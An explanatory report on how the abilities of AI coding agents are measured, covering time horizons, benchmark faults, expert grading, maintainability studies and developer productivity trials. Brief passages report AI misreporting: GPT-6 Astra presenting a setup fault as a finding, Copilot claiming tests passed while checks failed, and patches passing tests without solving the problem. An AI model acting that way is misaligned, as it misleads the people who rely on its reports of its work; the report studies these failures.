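The models did worse at tasks that called for judgement. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, and Newsroom America reports that the METR researchers who graded the designs considered none of them useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". The two findings are hard to reconcile, but both put the best models somewhere near the bar, and the second shows clear improvement in a year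 at work that no program can score. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

This pattern partly supports the verifiability argument. Models are weaker where automatic scores are unavailable, as Karpathy and Wei would expect, but they are improving there too. The results don't show whether that improvement is slower, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

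As agents improve, they have to be tested on longer tasks, which also makes measurement more expensive and less precise. If a task takes a working week, timing five people on it uses 200 hours of professional labour, and some of them may fail. Using experts' guesses of the time instead saves money but adds uncertainty for the long tasks needed to test the newest models. Open-ended tasks also need expert graders, who may disagree.

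### Two years from a 16-hour horizon

If a horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every d months, it reaches 16 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. Sixteen hours is only a convenient starting point, chosen because it was the limit of what METR's older tasks could measure.

| Doubling time | After one year | After two years | Two-year figure in 40-hour weeks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 months | 52 hours | 170 hours | 4 |
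| 4.3 months | 110 hours | 765 hours | 19 |
| 3.6 months | 160 hours | 1,600 hours | 41 |

A difference of a few months in the doubling time separates an agent that can do a month of work from one that can do most of a year's, which matters a lot to someone planning a two-year programming course. These figures are all for 50% success. If the 80% horizon stayed five times shorter, it would be about 153 hours instead of 765.

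*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of the labs' spending on computing. A lab that spends little on reinforcement learning can increase that spending tenfold without much effect on its total budget, but only a few times. The doubling time in November was 3.6 months, which gives no sign that the slowdown had begun.

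The trend could also continue on METR's tasks while progress elsewhere is slower. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose correctness is harder to check.

METR counts only connected work as a single task, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task. A connected programming job of 19 weeks almost never comes with complete instructions on the first day. The shop owner will see an early version, change the refund rule and add a country with different consumer law. Even if an agent had a 765-hour horizon on fully specified tasks, there might be very few such tasks for it to do.

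### Acceleration at Anthropic

Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over more of the research that improves them. METR investigated this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR interview staff and gave it internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training and forecasts.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thought AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was about 1.9 times as fast as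 before. That estimate was about 1.7 before the index included more internal models, so people who see only released models may underestimate the change.

The evidence for what caused the acceleration is weaker than the evidence for its speed. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible. Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

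Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the assessment that matters most for a forecast. If Amdahl's law applies to AI research, the remaining human steps will eventually limit the gain, so it would help to know which steps METR considered.

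Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, compares it with a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" it.

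The twofold estimate can't be applied directly to the table of horizons, because an index of benchmark scores and a time horizon use different scales. But a rough calculation shows how much faster progress could change the horizon. If the horizon now doubles every 4.3 months and began doubling 1.3 times as fast, it would grow from 16 hours to about 2,400 hours in two years. If it began doubling three times as fast, it would reach about 1.8 million hours, or nearly 900 working years. No one could time a person on such a task, and the time horizon would stop being a useful measure long before then.

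### Benchmarks that score code with tests

Developers also report the share of tasks that a model passes on fixed coding benchmarks. Many of these benchmarks use past changes to real software projects. The model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the change, and hidden tests check its solution.

Scores have risen so fast that benchmarks become outdated within months. On the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI had found design faults and contamination in SWE-bench Verified, the filtered benchmark behind Bhati's figure of 78%, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or their solutions have leaked into a model's training data, so that the model may reproduce an answer instead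 of working it out.

OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. A separate group of experienced engineers, five of whom reviewed each task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit found four main kinds of fault, which are easy to picture in the refund job:

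- A test is too strict if it requires the program to call its function "refund_share" when the instructions never mention the name.
- The instructions are incomplete if a hidden test expects the shop to refund postage and nothing in them suggests it.
- The tests cover too little if they try one refund at a time, so that code with the double-refund fault passes.
- The instructions are misleading if they ask for a refund of the list price, while the tests require a share of the amount paid.

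Three of these faults can make a good solution fail, and the third in the list, thin tests, lets a bad one pass. Both kinds of error seem to matter. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound tasks, and all of them, would score 70%. The best score was 80.3%, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those passes may be unfinished work, since thin tests were the most common fault the engineers found. They found it in 9.4% of the whole benchmark, more than twice the 4.1% that the investigating agents found. Supervisors most need to notice this kind of fault, because everything appears to work.

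Newer comparisons, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combine many benchmarks, which reduces the effect of a single bad one. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have since taken the top two places overall. These scores are useful for ranking models but can't be converted into the share of a programmer's job that a model can do.

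### Newcomers with complete instructions

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and well-specified so that they are fair to both people and agents. The people it times have therefore never seen the codebase. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and says its timings probably overestimate how long professionals would need for equivalent work in their own jobs.

This affects what a 16-hour horizon means inside a company. Suppose a freelancer needs 16 hours to repair the shop's payment code, including 12 hours to learn how the code works. The programmer who wrote it might need four. The repair counts as a 16-hour task for an agent that can do it, but the agent saves the shop only four hours of its programmer's time. If that programmer leaves, the agent saves much more. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about the advantage people gain from years of working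 on one system, or about how much of that advantage they could pass on to an agent in guidance files.

Complete instructions also remove much of the work that comes before the coding. A task in METR's suite would state whether the customer gets €20 or €13.33, so it couldn't test whether an agent would have asked. Even within the original suite, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which had more of the complications of real work. In later work, METR found that performance also dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six of the newest models, and human graders found that none met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

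The gap between these tests and everyday work may be very large. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's, so an agent that could handle 33-hour tasks on METR's scale could handle one-hour tasks at OpenAI. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because Naam derived the METR-style figures from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in kind as well as in tidiness. But OpenAI also reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original ones. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would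 predict. If that continues, METR's charts will overstate how quickly agents take over real programming work, as well as how much of it they can do now.

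## Expert grading of AI work

Automated tests can show that a program does what they check for. People who maintain a program for years also care whether others can read the code, whether it follows the project's conventions, and whether it breaks anything the tests don't cover. Several research groups have therefore asked experienced programmers to judge agents' work by the standards they apply to each other's.

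### Patches that passed the tests

In a March 2026 study, METR had four active maintainers review 296 patches (sets of changes to existing code) that AI agents had written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's projects: the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They either accepted each patch or asked for changes, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The models came out between mid-2024 and late 2025, and the newest was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results describe agents well behind today's.

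A rejection proves little on its own, because maintainers disagree about what good code looks like. METR therefore mixed in 47 patches that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as a perfect score and scaled the agents' results to match, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scored 50%. On this scale, the models scored an average of 24 points lower than on the automatic tests. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

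The scaling assumes that maintainers are equally fussy about good patches from people and from agents, which may not be true. METR was also in effect comparing finished human work with agents' first drafts, because programmers usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments, while the agents had one attempt and no comments. METR says that the result doesn't show a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and that better instructions could probably fix many of the faults.

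The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some passed the tests without solving the problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. On many tasks where earlier models would have failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's improvement came mostly from better code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

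METR also asked whether the maintainers' approval was rising more slowly than the test scores. It first estimated that approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly. When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to about 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The study therefore provides good evidence of the size of the gap between the two standards, but almost none on whether the gap was widening.

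### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI tested agents on a wider range of work, using tasks from its own staff. In the October test, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help. Only the data tools are close to ordinary programming, but the other areas test abilities that programmers also need, such as deciding what to investigate and explaining a result.

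The graders scored each piece of work against a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. The paper counts a task as ready for automation only if the work meets 100% of them.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that two-thirds of the work is done. Suppose the owner of the web shop has ten requirements for the refund page, and an agent meets nine but misses the rule that a refund can't exceed the payment. The page scores 90%, but the shop can't release it, and somebody still has to find the missed requirement. Hong and colleagues add that the models may have been collecting the easier points. The models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but struggled to turn them into workable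 experiments.

In one such experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automatic check might have missed the mistake because the code ran and produced numbers. A researcher who has made the same mistake before would suspect the setup after seeing so many missing answers. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to copy but still crammed too much into its chart, while the staff designer's version was clean and simple.

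No model passed any task in Hong's November test. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did reach the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also favoured their own output over better work by people, which is a problem for the many teams that have a model check its own results.

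The finding that no model met the standard on any task is a little less striking because Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task before publishing the October results. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If it keeps removing tasks that models master, only tasks that still need people will remain.

The models' overall ranking also depends on the choice of tasks. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 very difficult tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 19.3%, ahead of Fable 5.2 with 16.4%. Safety filters that block some biology and cybersecurity work lowered both scores. Yet Kan and colleagues call Astra bad at software engineering. An employer who wants to know what programmers still do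 better should look at results for programming work, since an average over many professions can hide a weakness in any of them.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers have already been paid to complete. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in all, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare each agent's result with a professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

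| Date of results | Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---:|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The November figures come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rates for Anthropic's Fable and Opus models both rose within months to about two and a half times their mid-2026 level.

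Most of these projects are not programming jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video and animation, audio, data analysis and web apps among the fields. Clients usually pay for code, or for work that depends heavily on it, only in the last two. An agent may well write code to draw a floor plan, but the evaluators judge the floor plan. So the index doesn't show that an agent could do 41% of a programmer's job.

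These results bear on the verifiability argument, the idea that AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result. No simple program can decide whether an animation is as good as a professional's, yet the best agent's success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about 13 months. Some of that increase reflects the very low starting point, but it should still worry people who expect their skills to stay human because only a person can judge the results.

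### Code that someone has to change later

Programmers care about maintainability, meaning how easily someone can change code safely, because they keep changing the same code for years. A client or grader, by contrast, can approve a piece of work and never look at it again. Researchers can measure maintainability by asking an agent to build on different versions of the same code and counting how often it succeeds with each version.

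Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, removed the code inside selected functions in real programs and had an agent rewrite it. They kept the new version only if it passed the existing tests. The agent then attempted the same follow-up task twice, starting once from the original human code and once from the agent's code. The models included Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the agent succeeded less often when it started from agent-written code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The average drop was about 4 points for fixing bugs and 8 points for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does).

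How the inherited code handled errors and unexpected input was a better clue to the difference than standard measures of length and complexity, which didn't explain it. In the refund program, for example, a person might write a function that looks up how much the shop has already refunded and stops with an error if the order doesn't exist. An agent might write one that returns €0 instead. If no test tries a missing order, both versions pass. Later, another agent adds a page for the shop's staff and relies on the function to reject mistyped order numbers. The first version rejects them, but with the second the shop may send money for an order nobody placed.

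The odds that only the human version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high when the agent's version had changed behaviour of this kind. This is only a partial explanation. When Patel and colleagues used an AI judge to trace individual failures, the judge linked only about a fifth to such a change.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 100 sequences of three consecutive changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Each agent made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier steps and once from its own. The study covered five coding systems, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. All ten combinations did worse when they built on their own code, completing on average 5.6 percentage points fewer of the new tasks.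 The gap was larger at the third change than at the second.

The gap was much wider when the earlier features also had to keep working. The agents then succeeded 33.6% of the time on the developers' code and 19.6% on their own code. No combination made all three changes without a failure in more than 24% of the sequences.

Most of the damage came from unrepaired mistakes. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's code was already failing the tests for an earlier change when the next task began, and only 1.9% of those cases ended with everything working. When their earlier code passed those tests, the agents did about as well building on it as on the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that agents leave behind broken features more than code that is hard to work with.

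The 1.9% figure comes from an experiment in which the agents couldn't see the tests and weren't asked to repair earlier work. In an ordinary project, an agent could usually run the tests and see the failures. The tests still wouldn't reveal a fault that nobody had tested for, such as the double refund.

The two experiments partly disagree. Patel and colleagues found a drop in performance even when the agent's code had passed the existing tests, while Pan and colleagues found no measurable drop. The experiments used different models, systems and tasks. Pan's team used small changes, with a median of 17 changed lines in the developers' version, while Patel's team found some of its largest drops on a benchmark of longer changes across several files. Untidy code may cause less trouble when the changes are small. The results are also closer than they first appear, because Pan's estimate for new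 tasks on code that passed the earlier tests allows for a drop of up to 4 points, about the same as the average drop Patel's team found for bug fixes.

*Needle in the Repo* (2026) tests maintainability more directly. Each of its 21 C++ tasks checks whether an agent adds a feature in a way that leaves the program easy to extend, test and understand. The average configuration of model and tools solved 36.2% of the tasks, and the best solved 12 of the 21 (57.1%). No configuration solved any of the five hardest. Small differences in score mean little with so few tasks, but the five unsolved ones suggest specific design mistakes that a reviewer could learn to look for.

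In these experiments, an agent always makes the next change to the code, but records from public projects show that a person usually does. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) finds that people do about 83% of the maintenance on AI-written files, and *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) finds that people made almost nine in ten of the later commits that modified agents' code. Those shares may fall as teams give agents more of the maintenance.

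It is harder to tell from these records whether agents' code is better or worse than people's. In the first study, developers changed AI-written files less often than human-written ones, and by smaller amounts. That could mean that the code was sound, that hardly anyone used it, or that people found it too hard to understand to change. In the second study, the same code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, can appear to last longer than human code on one measure and to need changing sooner on another. Results also vary widely between projects. In one, developers later changed 17% of the lines that agents had written under human supervision and 93% of the lines people had written. In another, the figures were 73% and 1%, though the 73% is based on only 30 lines. To interpret a claim that AI code "survives longer", a manager needs to know which project it comes from and how survival was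 measured.

### Choosing between ideas

Programmers often have to choose between designs before anyone has built them. Researchers use a similar skill when they judge which of two proposed projects is more promising. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and compared the models' choices with experts' labels. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

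Guessing at random would match about half of the 92 labels on average, and would match 55 or more (roughly 60%) about once in 25 attempts. The best model may therefore have had some judgement, but the evidence that it did better than guessing is weak. When Wang (2026) reran the test in November, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it. A score below chance may be bad luck, or the model may consistently prefer something the experts dislike, which a lab might be able to correct quite easily.

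Agents also find it difficult to come up with good ideas, even when a computer can score the results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a technique for training AI models, then compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. The study tested only one technique in one field.

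### Which weaknesses are shrinking

AI agents have improved most clearly at finishing a defined piece of work to a professional standard. The Remote Labor Index shows this across many kinds of project, and Epoch AI's chart task, once a test, is now part of the daily routine. Code quality also improved, at least between the Claude models that METR's maintainers reviewed. A course that taught people to tidy up an agent's naming and formatting would train them for work that is disappearing.

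If Epoch AI's average scores from October and November are comparable, Anthropic's leading model improved from 65% to about 82% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while OpenAI's stayed at 65% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A weakness can therefore shrink in one company's models and persist in another's, and what matters to a team is the weakness of the agent it uses.

Of the models' weaknesses, poor judgement about which ideas or results are important shows the least sign of improving. The newer models did no better than the older ones on TASTE. In October, Epoch AI's graders saw a model mistake a setup fault for a discovery, and in November they found that models still struggled to identify the key findings. But METR's November update suggests otherwise, since its graders thought models had clearly improved within a year at designing tests of AI systems. TASTE covers only three months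 and 92 pairs, so it can't show that models have stopped improving at judgement.

Nobody can yet say with any confidence whether maintainability and originality will stay human strengths, because the experiments on them haven't tested several generations of models on the same tasks. A software team could fill part of this gap from its own records. It could collect past choices between two designs where later work showed which was better, and ask each new model to choose without seeing the outcome. Its programmers could take the same test on decisions they weren't involved in, which would show whether their judgement was still better than the models'.

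## Studies of developers working with agents

Researchers who grade finished patches learn little about what the programmer did while the agent wrote them. Others have studied that work directly, by watching programmers, timing them, or analysing what they merge into public projects.

### Seven stages of supervision

Engineers studied how people supervise machines long before coding agents existed. Thomas Sheridan's model of human supervisory control describes how people oversee systems such as aircraft autopilots and industrial robots in five stages. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, teaches it by turning the plan into commands, monitors its progress, intervenes if something needs to change, and learns from the result. To correct a command, the supervisor returns to the teaching stage, and they use what they have learned in the next plan.

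*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) examined how well this model fits coding agents. The team, based mainly at the South Korean university KAIST, watched 19 developers with 3 to 26 years of experience. Each developer spent about 40 minutes on a task from their own work, using their usual agents and thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervised the agents. From the diagrams and recordings, the researchers derived seven stages of supervision: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

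Suppose a programmer takes the web shop's refund button through these stages. The plan states the refund rule, the files the agent may change, and how to tell when the job is done. Someone supervising an autopilot would still have to translate the plan into commands, but a coding agent can act on it directly, so planning includes the first round of teaching. One participant, who was adding a dashboard and a delete feature to a program, said they kept revising the plan with AI until they were satisfied, and only then assigned the work.

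While the agent runs, the programmer can monitor it by reading its commands and edits. If it starts rewriting the whole payment system, for example, the programmer can stop it and go back to the plan. The programmer can also just wait. Participants saw waiting as a separate stage. Some used it to plan a job for another agent, and one sometimes watched YouTube.

Next, the programmer reviews the result by running the tests, reading the changes and trying the button. Sheridan's model includes this in monitoring, but the participants kept it separate. The participant with the dashboard said that a plan can't capture everything they intend, and that they see what the agent guessed only when they review its work. In the shop, the programmer may not think about the three-for-two offer on shirts until the new page offers €20 for one of them.

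The programmer can then teach the agent the right rule and let it try again, or fix the code by hand, as one participant did because it was faster than asking. Either way, another review follows. Finally, the programmer may update the project's assets, for example by adding the shirt rule to the guidance file. The supervisor in Sheridan's model learns from experience, but here the programmer writes the lesson down for the agent and so gives up a little of the advantage that came from knowing it.

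Park and colleagues also analysed 102 Reddit threads containing 12,912 comments, from May to August 2026, to see how developers cope with this work. Some commenters had already handed parts of their supervision to other agents.

| Stage | Work that some developers hand to agents |
|---|---|
| Plan | Asking the developer about missing details, or criticising another model's plan |
| Monitor | Noticing that an agent is stuck, and helping it |
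| Review | Looking for faults, security problems, missing tests and needless complexity |
| Teach | Sending a reviewing agent's complaints back to the agent that wrote the code |
| Update assets | Recording each mistake in a file that later runs will read |

Developers delegated review more than any other task. Some used models from several companies because each had its own blind spots, a weakness that Catalini and colleagues expect in AI checkers. Others ran separate reviews for security, missing tests and overcomplicated design, because a reviewer that looked for everything at once tended to give generic advice.

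They also did some of the work themselves. Small edits were often quicker to make than to describe. One developer periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent, to keep an accurate picture of the program. We would expect this from the Stanford model of linked tasks, since writing some of the code helps a person supervise the rest.

The Reddit evidence shows that these habits exist, but not how common they are. The researchers picked the threads with the most material on supervision, and most came from forums devoted to Claude Code or Codex. In a first batch of 30 threads, they marked 366 passages about review and only 40 about manual fixes, but people may write most about whatever annoys them, so these counts don't measure how developers divide their time. The researchers also explained Sheridan's model to the participants before asking them to draw their diagrams, which may have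 made the diagrams resemble it. Nobody compared the results of different ways of supervising, so a teacher could use the seven stages to plan a course but wouldn't know which stage needs the most time.

### METR's productivity trials

In early 2025, METR tried to measure how much time AI saves experienced open-source developers. It recruited 16 of them, who chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. METR (2026) reports that the tasks took 19% longer with AI. On average, the developers believed that AI had saved them around a fifth of their time, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

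Random assignment makes this good evidence about those developers and those tools. It is much weaker evidence about programmers today, because the trial took place when agents were only just becoming everyday products. The developers also knew their projects well, so the AI had less to contribute than it would have had with newcomers. The finding about their beliefs may hold for longer, since better tools don't necessarily make people better at guessing how long a job would have taken without the tools.

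METR began another trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 codebases.

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

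In February 2026, METR judged the newer results unreliable. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. Among those who took part, 30–50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take the developer 20.

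A few missing tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a programmer has four tasks that take 5 hours each with or without an agent, and a fifth that takes 20 hours by hand but 2 with an agent. All five take 40 hours by hand and 22 with the agent, a saving of 45%. If the programmer doesn't submit the fifth task to the trial, the measured saving is zero, because the other four take 20 hours either way.

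*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, supports this explanation. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, which were the tasks they had most reason to hold back. Still, 12% is modest, and the largest estimated speedup for any developer was only 25%.

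The trial had other problems. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and that the true effect is larger than it measured, but it calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger it is.

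Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) followed up with a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. The median answer for speed was three times as fast, while the median answers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can increase more than value because people are tempted to use AI for quick but unimportant work. If an agent builds the shop's owner a sales chart in ten minutes instead of two days, the programmer has become much faster at making charts, but the chart has no value if the owner never looks at it.

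There are good reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know how badly developers misjudged the effect in 2025, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven respondents who claimed the most extreme gains, and concluded that both had overstated the change.

Respondents also recalled that AI had made their work about 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during the months when METR's trial found that it was slowing developers down. The survey and the trial covered different people, and the survey asked about value rather than time, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on memory. The survey is good evidence that many technical workers feel much more productive with AI. A manager who wants to know how much time agents save would do better to time the team on tasks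 randomly assigned to be done with or without them, if the team agrees.

### What people merge

Public codebases show what programmers produce without relying on their own beliefs about their speed. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests merged into OpenAI's Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each change without AI, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then added up each day's work for 41 core contributors.

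In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors did work that would have taken an estimated 24 hours or more without AI on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. The earlier figure comes from two days out of 101, and the share was around 1% in the second half of 2025, so the recent rise is steeper than the year-on-year comparison suggests. On about three-quarters of the days in the second quarter of 2026, the estimate was still below 12 hours.

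Epoch AI treats these figures as an upper limit on the time AI saved, because engineers without AI would have built less, or built it differently. The estimates are also rough. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI works out when people worked from the dates on their saved changes, so a week's work saved all at once on Friday would be counted as if it were all done that day. People who build a coding agent for a living are also probably better than most at using one.

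A larger output doesn't show what the developers themselves did. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examines how 1,701 developers handled 9,427 pull requests from Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Cursor. The data end in August 2025, so the agents are old by now. The study compares core developers, roughly the top fifth by share of a project's pull requests, with the rest, whom it calls peripheral.

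Core developers used agents most often for documentation and tests, which made up 43% of their accepted agent pull requests. Peripheral developers used agents about equally for documentation, testing, new features and bug fixes. Perhaps core developers could write features faster themselves, or trusted agents less with them. The study doesn't show which, but the first explanation would fit METR's early trial, where people who knew their projects well lost time by using AI.

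Many projects run automatic builds and tests on every change. Peripheral developers merged 19% of their agent pull requests without running any of these checks, compared with 11% for core developers. In one case, Copilot posted a message that all tests were passing while the project's checks were failing. After several more rounds, the developer merged the change with two checks still failing.

Cynthia and colleagues classified a sample of 340 review comments by core and peripheral developers. In each group, more than half of the comments concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change later. Only 25% of the core developers' comments and 18% of the peripheral developers' comments pointed out faults in what the code did. None of the peripheral developers' comments concerned timing, the category that would include the double refund from two browser tabs. The sample included only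 170 comments by peripheral developers, and the overall difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant, but a course could easily test whether its students notice timing faults.

It is less clear how often people edited the agents' code. In its main results, the paper reports that core developers changed 28% of the pull requests they accepted and peripheral developers changed 23.5%, a total of 1,653 pull requests. However, its description of the method mentions 4,339 pull requests with changes by developers, which would be nearly two-thirds of those accepted. Most edits were small, though a few core developers rewrote large parts of the agent's code.

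### Bun's port to Rust

Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, with 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. Memory management mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks, in which a program holds on to memory it no longer needs. The Rust compiler rejects many of these mistakes, but translating 535,496 lines of code into Rust by hand seemed infeasible.

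*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents did the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026, with Sumner supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at once. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product, but it describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

Sumner made the main decisions:

- Bun would move to Rust, instead of staying in Zig with stricter coding rules.
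- The agents would translate everything at once, because a gradual move would need temporary code to connect the old and new parts.
- The new code would follow the old structure closely, so that the team could still maintain it, and the tidying would come later.
- A porting guide, which Claude wrote up after about three hours of discussion with Sumner, would set out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust.
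- The agents would start with a trial on three of the 1,448 files.
- The team would merge the new version when all the tests passed, but wait longer before releasing it.

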